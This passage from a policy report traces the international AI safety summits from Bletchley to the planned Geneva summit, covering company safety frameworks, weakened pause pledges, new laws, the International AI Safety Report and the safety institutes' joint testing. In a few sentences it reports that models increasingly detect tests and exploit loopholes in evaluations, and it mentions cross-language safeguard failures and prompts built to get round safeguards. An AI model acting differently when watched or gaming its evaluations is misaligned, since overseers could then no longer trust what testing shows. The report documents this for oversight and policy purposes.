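The Future of Life Institute instead had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including public documents and survey replies. Anthropic received the best grade for a safety framework, a B-. The institute is also an advocate. It organised the 2023 pause letter, which one of the seven experts, Stuart Russell, signed. Still, its reviewers largely agreed with SaferAI that companies often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

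| Signatory | Home country | Framework for severe risks | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | United States | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | United States | Yes | 20% | C |
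| Amazon | United States | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | United States | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | United States | Yes | 16% | D |
| Magic | United States | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| IBM | United States | Other document | Not scored | Not graded |
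| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Other document | Not scored | Not graded |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Not scored | F |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | No | Not scored | D- |
| 01.AI | China | No | Not scored | Not graded |
| Inflection AI | United States | No | Not scored | Not graded |
| MiniMax | China | No | Not scored | Not graded |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No | Not scored | Not graded |

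There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that this often remains unclear and that companies should pay outsiders to check, which Anthropic and G42 had said they would do. The clearest failure that Stelling and colleagues describe is xAI's. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. The model also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which xAI published a month later, no longer included those thresholds.

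One piece of evidence on the other side is that in 2026 Anthropic held back general access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute counts Mythos among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have done the same without a published framework.

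### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which is close to what all the signatories later promised. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

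Much of Anthropic's new policy still fits the Seoul commitments. The company publishes the policy, keeps a record of its versions and has committed to outside audits. The Future of Life Institute considers the policy comparatively detailed, but wants numerical thresholds instead of verbal ones. However, the policy departs from the plain wording of the 2024 commitments on stopping. The signatories promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for a company whose rivals were close behind.

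Anthropic could point to another passage in the commitments, which allows a company's approach to evolve if it publishes its reasons. But that passage refers to the evolving state of the science, and a competitor catching up is a commercial development. A company could also technically keep the commitments by redefining its thresholds so that a model counts as intolerably risky only if it is more dangerous than those already on the market. Each risky release would then make the next one look acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in this way, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

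The practical argument for the change is stronger. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones can overtake it, and the public faces the same danger from somebody else's model. But that was also true in May 2024, and it is why 16 companies made the promise together. If each may drop the promise when the others don't stop, it lapses when competition is fiercest and it is most needed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify, which companies cannot arrange without governments.

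### The thresholds that governments did not set

Governments had also set themselves the task in Seoul of developing proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Ministers described this only as an "ambition" in their joint text, but Donelan said more firmly that governments would collaborate to set the thresholds.

The governments did not publish joint thresholds before Paris, and the Paris summit statement contains none. Attention to the thresholds seems to have faded even before the summit. In November 2024 the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference where companies reported on their frameworks. Two months later *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, named three projects that needed progress reports in Paris: the company frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the institutes'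 network. The governments' thresholds were not among them.

A change of government in Washington made agreement less likely. Dennis and colleagues expected the incoming Trump administration to care more about national security than about safety. Thresholds were also hard to define. Governments could define them by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Testers can check that, but the results are a poor guide to the danger once a company has added safeguards. Governments could instead define thresholds by the probability and scale of harm, as regulators do for nuclear plants. Companies would then know how safe they must be, but nobody can yet calculate such probabilities for AI with much confidence. Ministers would also have to say publicly what chance of mass casualties they would accept.

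Companies chose their own standards because none had been agreed. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, published in June 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, acknowledged that the risks and thresholds in existing frameworks vary. The Seoul commitments told companies to take advice from their home governments on thresholds and follow relevant international agreements, but this had little effect because there was no international agreement on the thresholds.

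### How parts of the promises became law

The EU, California and New York have since made some of the Seoul promises compulsory. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that covers how it identifies, assesses and reduces risks. It also agrees, much as companies did at Seoul, to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the Act and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model.

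California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. Unlike the ministers in Seoul, California's legislators put numbers on the harm they were worried about: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But they did not say what probability of such an incident is acceptable, so companies still decide when a model is too dangerous. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

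A company that breaks its own framework in California can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies that spend billions on computing. It also gives them a reason to keep their promises vague, since specific ones are easier to break. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. A company with separate compliance and voluntary frameworks can weaken its voluntary promises without necessarily breaking the law.

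Supporters of the Seoul commitments can reasonably claim that they prepared the way for these laws. By the time California legislators required frameworks, a dozen companies had written one, so it was hard to argue that writing one was impossible or premature. The drafters of the EU code could draw on the same documents. But the commitments did not prompt the EU to legislate. After years of negotiation, EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies made their promises in Seoul.

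Critics can reply that voluntary promises give governments an excuse to put off legislation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and the ministry answered that the agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". The Labour government elected two months later promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so a year later, as Ritchie and colleagues record. Yet even before the first summit, Sunak had decided against legislating, so the commitments did more to help his ministers answer their critics than to cause the delay.

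The parliament of South Korea, the other host, passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit. The Act took effect in January 2026 and includes safety and transparency duties, according to the OECD. Both hosts had announced the same voluntary commitments, but only South Korea passed a law in the months that followed, so Britain's delay seems to have been a political choice rather than a consequence of what the companies promised.

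## Why did the agenda widen at Paris and New Delhi?

The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the official programme was mostly about investment, jobs, energy and access to AI. Participants who wanted to discuss the frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, describes this in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. A year later in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

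The French and Indian governments deliberately widened the agenda. Both argued that a few countries and companies dominated AI while much of the world had little access to it. Both also wanted to attract investment.

### What France wanted from the Paris summit

France's five themes, each with its own workstream, were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The dangers discussed at Bletchley fell mainly under trust. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the governance working group, write that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. They set out to map the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, so safety frameworks were one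 item among many.

Public interest AI serves needs the market may neglect, such as a medical assistant in a language with few paying users. In the Paris summit statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, participants announced a platform and incubator to help such projects with data, computing power, talent and money. The platform became Current AI, a foundation that started with about $400 million in pledges.

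Participants also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits. The International Energy Agency promised to open an observatory that April to collect data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. Technology companies joined a coalition for sustainable AI, and governments planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

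In the statement, governments said they wanted to narrow inequalities, help developing countries build their own AI capacity and avoid market concentration. They also favoured open models, in which France had a commercial interest because its leading AI company, Mistral, publishes many of its models. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the summit was about showing commitment to faster AI development and adjusting to Donald Trump's return to office.

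Safety got one short paragraph near the end of the statement. Governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He wanted to talk about opportunity, and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", BusinessCloud reported. The United States then declined to sign the statement and gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette.

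The Times reported during the summit that the Americans had demanded a text without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Governments left existential risk out of the final statement, but this did not secure an American signature. They had put sustainability in the statement's title and referred to the United Nations several times, and many observers suspected that the Trump administration also disliked the language about inclusion. If The Times was right, France was not solely responsible for dropping the most severe risks.

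Explaining why Britain did not sign, a spokesperson said that the government "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" but that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Asked by reporters whether Britain was following Washington, the spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US."

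The government repeated this explanation almost word for word in July, when Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The complaint about national security was accurate, since the statement barely addresses the subject. It also fitted British policy at the time. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and he renamed UK AISI days after the summit. The complaint about governance is harder to judge, because ministers did not specify what practical details they wanted. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted, also contained few practical details.

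Pinsent Masons, a law firm, suggested that Britain's refusal had more to do with rhetoric and signals to the market and trade partners than with a major change of policy. The Law Gazette suggested that Britain and the United States had refused for opposite reasons, and that Britain found the text too weak.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later counts against its official explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. If those omissions had decided the matter in Paris, Britain should have refused again. But the United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whereas signing in Paris would have separated Britain from a new American administration whose goodwill it wanted on trade. Ministers may also have decided that a second refusal was not worth the diplomatic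 damage.

Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Paris statement. Britain and the United States were the only G7 members that did not. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit, 22 signed in Paris. Besides Britain and the United States, the exceptions were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Canada's signature shows that a close American ally could support the text even when the United States did not. But Canada's decision was easier to explain than Britain's, because Canada had founded the Global Partnership on AI with France, and the Paris statement continued much of that organisation's work on responsible AI.

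### What India wanted from New Delhi

India described its aim as "AI for All", meaning accessible and affordable technology and more cooperation between countries, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*. India organised the summit around seven themes, called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency.

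*New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, describes voluntary initiatives for most of the themes. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. For example, a country whose clinics use AI to screen for tuberculosis could explain its method to another country's health ministry. Governments also listed a network for scientific institutions and guidance on retraining workers.

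In the declaration, governments only "take note" of most of these initiatives, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without promising to support it. They recognised that poorer countries need affordable computing power, but none promised an amount, a price or a date.

Safety was one of seven themes at New Delhi. India's programme called it "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration renamed it "Secure and Trusted AI". In another theme, "inclusion" for social empowerment became "access". Both changes suited the Trump administration, which may help explain why the United States endorsed this declaration after refusing the Paris one. Under the security theme, governments supported "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, but did not say what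 developers should do about a dangerous model.

MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the list of endorsers a diplomatic victory for India. The declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that the United States, China, Britain and Canada had all endorsed.

AI developers and other organisations also made voluntary commitments at the summit. One was to improve the testing of AI across languages and cultures, with new datasets and benchmarks for languages that developers have neglected, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This matters for safety as well as access, since researchers have found that some models refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a less common language. But the organisations may choose their own tools and methods,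 and they did not promise to delay or withhold a model that does badly, whereas companies in Seoul had promised to stop if they could not control a severe risk.

India reported that investors had pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology start-ups, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes*. India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

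### Focus or inclusion

Critics of the change argue that the series lost its purpose. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote that no other forum concentrated on the most capable AI systems. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations also discuss AI, but they cover topics from ethics to economic development. Velasco and colleagues worried that a wider agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into other debates, such as how to regulate social media. It would then be harder to keep the few companies that build frontier AI, and the governments responsible for them, working on the same problem.

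Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bluntly in his RUSI commentary that the organisers had removed risk from the agenda rather than just giving it a lower priority, and had relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. He wrote that present harms also received little attention. He thought the timing was especially bad because the heads of leading companies were saying that AI as capable as humans at most mental work might arrive within a few years.

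The opposing view is that a small group had no right to decide which AI problems the world should discuss. According to the United Nations, its secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Paris summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few". He warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", with most developing countries left out.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Africa's rate is 37%, compared with 67% worldwide, and almost half of all data centres are in the United States. Developers train most leading models on data that underrepresents people in Africa, Asia and Latin America, who have to use systems designed for other places. Okolo and Raji also argue that rich countries write most of the rules, and that poorer countries come under pressure to copy them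 even when the rules don't suit local conditions.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows that a different group of countries may prioritise different risks. Like European rules and debates, the strategy covers bias and job losses, but it also treats pollution and threats to African values as major categories of risk. It includes electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. These subjects were not on the Bletchley agenda, and few of the governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration would have put them first.

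The table compares what governments and companies agreed at each summit.

| Summit | United States | China | Britain | Canada | Severe risks in the text | New promises by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Catastrophic harm from misuse or problems of control | Cooperation with governments on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed | Weapons and AI that evades human oversight | Safety frameworks, thresholds and a promise to stop |
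| Paris, 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | None | Coalition for sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | None | Testing in more languages and cultures |

Critics of the wider agenda are right that governments stopped saying anything specific about severe risks, but they may overstate what the earlier summits achieved. China did not take part in the testing session at Bletchley or the leaders' meeting for Seoul, so the United States, China and the companies had discussed severe risks together only in some sessions. Governments also failed to agree thresholds after Seoul, while the agenda was still narrow.

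It is also doubtful that France or India could have obtained a stronger text. Vance had come to Paris to argue against putting safety first, and any declaration on severe risks would probably have lacked the signature of the United States, where most frontier AI is built. But France could have held an official session on the companies' frameworks without asking anyone to sign anything. Governments could have used it to ask about the missing frameworks and the vague thresholds. The wider agenda crowded out that discussion, which was probably its clearest drawback.

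The inclusion argument is stronger as a criticism of the first summits than as a defence of the later ones. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and seven signed in Paris, along with the African Union Commission. India was the first developing country to host a summit. These countries gained more say over what the summits discussed, but little of what they needed to build or run AI themselves. Current AI's $400 million was substantial, but tiny beside the sums Macron and India announced for their own countries. Governments in New Delhi agreed that access to computing power matters, but did not say who would pay for it.

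The argument also conflates who attends a summit with what they discuss. Kenya and Nigeria have as much reason as Britain to worry about an AI-assisted pandemic, and fewer hospitals and laboratories to respond with. They could have joined a larger meeting that was still about frontier AI. But poorer countries may reasonably object if rich ones invite them to speak only about safety.

### The Oxford-led proposals

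In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues, a group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a way to have both. The memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Its co-authors, who include Bengio, researchers from Chinese institutions and employees of Google DeepMind, did not all agree with every recommendation.

One proposal would split each summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and differences between national rules. A core group of governments would set its agenda, with leading AI companies as members or observers. The second would be open to many more countries and cover how AI can serve the public, and the host would choose its agenda. Governments would concentrate on the first track when they negotiated a declaration, so that a dispute over, say, copyright could not weaken the text on dangerous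 models.

The core group would consist of places with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the European Union. Their list includes the United States, China, Britain, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. They acknowledge that outsiders may consider the group elitist, and would review its membership periodically. But countries without AI companies would have no obvious way to earn a seat, and many of them would still be affected by the group's decisions.

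The group proposed that the summit should rotate among regions, with members of the core group in each region bidding to host it. Hosts would be chosen two years in advance. The past, present and next hosts would plan together as a "troika", as in the G20. Each host could then emphasise its own interests without abandoning work its predecessor had begun.

They recommended a small team to provide support between summits. It would stay on from one host to the next, keep records and track promises, and each host would add its own staff. They rejected a full secretariat for now because it would need money and long negotiations, and because its location could cause distrust. If the OECD provided it, for instance, China would have to rely on an organisation it doesn't belong to. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits to check progress and respond to new developments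 in AI.

Hosts may dislike even this much structure. Macron might have been less interested in hosting if Britain and South Korea had already settled the main agenda. But without an agreed core agenda, each new host can drop the previous summit's unfinished work, as France did in Paris with the thresholds.

Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed combining the subjects at all. He expected a summit that tried to cover extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth to produce weak results on each. He wanted separate safety talks, first between Britain and the United States and later with other countries. He thought a narrow focus on the most advanced models would suit the Trump administration better than broad regulation. The Paris declaration of November 2026, a text on AI safety signed outside the summit series, is closer to that approach.

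In their July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues renewed most of their proposals. The United Nations had meanwhile started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members. This weakens the case for making the summits universal, since countries outside a core group could be heard at the UN instead. Velasco and colleagues also worry that large public events could displace steady work on frontier AI.

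### The Swiss plan for Geneva

The Swiss government has adopted some of these ideas, though not the main one. The summit's theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities will be AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These priorities resemble the subjects of the two proposed tracks, but the government has presented them as parts of one programme for everybody, without a core group or a separate negotiation on advanced AI. Safe use also differs from safe development, since a hospital can use a diagnostic tool safely while a developer elsewhere trains a model that it cannot control.

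The choice of host followed no formal procedure. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to hold the summit and left the decision to the meeting in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Under the 2025 proposals, Switzerland could not have bid, because it was not on the list suggested for the core group. But hosts share the work in a way that comes close to a troika, and Swiss officials prepared their offer with India. According to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*, Guy Parmelin named the 2027 and 2028 hosts in New Delhi, so the Emirates received about two years' notice, as Velasco and colleagues had recommended.

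In August 2026 the Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of coordinating the summit. She is a physicist who from 2016 to 2025 led CERN, the laboratory Sunak had once wanted to imitate for AI. Her task, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), is to attract senior participants and encourage initiatives that last beyond the event. She knows how to run a scientific institution that depends on many governments, but her appointment is for this summit, and the estimated 6 million francs is for the main event rather than a permanent staff. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says they will have no influence on the agenda or political results.

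Albert Rosti's promise of "stable and effective processes" could mean several things. Ambassador Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, offered one clue in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, published by the Digital Watch Observatory, when he said that Switzerland would try to build on existing processes instead of duplicating them. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications also plans a series of events before the summit, called Road to Geneva, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can discuss the summit's themes. These events would continue discussion between summits, but they are open consultations, not the working meetings of ministers and technical experts that Velasco and colleagues have in mind.

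The Geneva summit may focus even more on inclusion. NDTV reported that it will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual United Nations event about practical uses of AI. This will make it easier for poorer countries to send delegates, since many already have diplomatic missions in the city. It will also put delegates among people who are mainly interested in using AI for health, education or farming.

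ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) records that Swiss groups in a consultation were frustrated with summits that agree on principles but do not carry them out. They wanted something more practical than another declaration, such as governance toolkits, audit templates, pilot projects and help for small businesses. Some wanted Switzerland to distinguish itself with "proof of implementation". Most of these measures would help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Switzerland could apply the same standard to frontier developers by asking the Seoul signatories to report publicly on which promises they had kept. The Swiss government's plans are still open enough to add a session for this, which would not require a new treaty or a permanent secretariat.

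## What work continues between the summits?

Two projects have continued from one summit to the next, regardless of the host's agenda. Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and the dangers it poses. Public institutes from nine countries and the European Union compare their methods of testing AI models. The United States helped to start both projects but has since distanced itself from parts of each.

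### How scientists write the report

Governments choose the report's advisers but not its authors. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The EU, the United Nations and the OECD also have nominees. Some governments send scientists and others send officials. In July 2025 the panel included Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser; a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences; a Sony executive nominated by Japan; and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

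Bengio appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. More than 30 people wrote the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then commented on a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere. The writers considered these comments but did not have to accept them.

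If a country's nominee thinks a chapter exaggerates the danger of AI-designed pathogens, she can argue for a change when the panel meets, which it must do at least twice for each report. Bengio has to look for a consensus, but if he can't find one, he decides. If the nominee still disagrees with the near-final version, she can have her objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but neither she nor her government can remove the chapter.

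Britain and Canada share the work. Britain's technology ministry provides operational support, and the Crown owns the copyright. The second report lists nine secretariat staff at UK AISI and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded. The partnership began with the project, when the British technology secretary announced the panel and its rules during a visit to Mila in February 2024, as the UK government reported at the time.

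Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Until then, the project depends heavily on one government's willingness to support it. Beyond logistics, the secretariat advises Bengio on whom to recruit and how to make the text useful to policymakers, and it coordinates the edits after the panel has commented. The UK government says that neither governments nor companies influenced the content of the first full report. Bengio's control over the wording supports that claim, but a government that distrusts Britain might prefer a secretariat elsewhere.

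The rules require the report to be neutral on policy, so ministers can draw their own lessons. Two did so in forewords to the second report. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt the technology. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety for India and other developing countries was closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

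This neutrality makes the report less useful for resolving what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The writers can say how strong the evidence is for each risk, but not how much evidence a government should need before it acts, which is often what ministers disagree about.

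### What has changed between editions

The writers published an interim report with 75 contributors in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*). The first full report, by about 100 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. AI then changed too quickly for an annual report to keep up, so Bengio's team issued two shorter updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full report appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before leaders met in New Delhi.

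The report became narrower in scope even as the summits took on more topics. The first full report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, partly because a new UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, deals with the broader effects. The second report still discusses jobs and people's growing reliance on AI.

Three findings in the second report show how much changed in a year. The first is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was under ten minutes. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and newer models have since completed much longer tasks.

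The second concerns biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A novice might still fail, since making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains hard to judge how much of an obstacle these are.

The third finding makes the other two harder to interpret. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in real use, and testers may miss a dangerous ability.

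Much of this evidence comes from the companies. They ran the tests that led to the new biological safeguards, and their security teams supplied much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. An independent panel can judge whether a company's evidence is sound only if the company releases it.

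### How the method differs from that of the climate panel

The International AI Safety Report differs from its model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), mainly in who approves the text.

At the IPCC, scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and then delegates from its 195 member governments go through it line by line until they agree. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but governments can remove material from the summary. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The scientists kept the analysis in the longer report, which fewer people read.

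This procedure makes it hard for governments to dispute a finding later, because their own delegates have approved it, so climate negotiations can start from an agreed account of the science. By contrast, no government has to accept any of the findings in the International AI Safety Report, even if it nominated an adviser.

The disadvantage is that agreement takes a long time. A full IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, and even changing the rules is slow. When delegates discussed a review of the panel's principles, they agreed to set up a contact group, invite proposals from each delegation and ask the secretariat to compile them, according to an IPCC document. An AI report that took as long as an IPCC assessment would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

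The simpler procedure let Bengio publish the second AI report on time without American support. The panel list of July 2025 included 30 countries and three international organisations, and the list in the 2026 report is the same except that the United States is missing. Bengio said that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. At the IPCC, which works by consensus, an American objection could have delayed or weakened the summary. But because the US government did not back the AI report, it can more easily dismiss the findings, and it has more authority than any other government over the companies they concern.

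Giving one person the final word also has a drawback. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so people who think such fears are exaggerated may suspect that he chose the evidence to fit his views. The best answer to that suspicion is that the contributors included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI, as a senior adviser, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor as a writer. Because AI changes every few months, the arrangement seems better than line-by-line approval, provided that the chair keeps recruiting people who disagree with him.

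### The institutes' network

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco in November 2024. Members announced a joint mission statement, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya took part in Sunak's smaller session on testing at Bletchley. China and India are not members, so the network shares methods among governments that mostly trust one another but leaves out one of the two main AI powers.

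At the San Francisco meeting the network also presented its first joint test. The institutes had tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Two larger exercises followed. The second exercise was published on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results. The third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered AI agents. Members presented it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States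 took part in neither of these two exercises, though it attended the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both free to download | For fraud and data leaks, two unnamed models, one of them free to download |
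| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu | For fraud and data leaks: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu |
| Risks | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, attempts to get round safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |
| Size | 699 English prompts, which most languages had in full | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language |
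| Source | Vij and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |

### What the institutes learned about comparing results

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. They gave each model the same prompts in translation. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. Models did worst on prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

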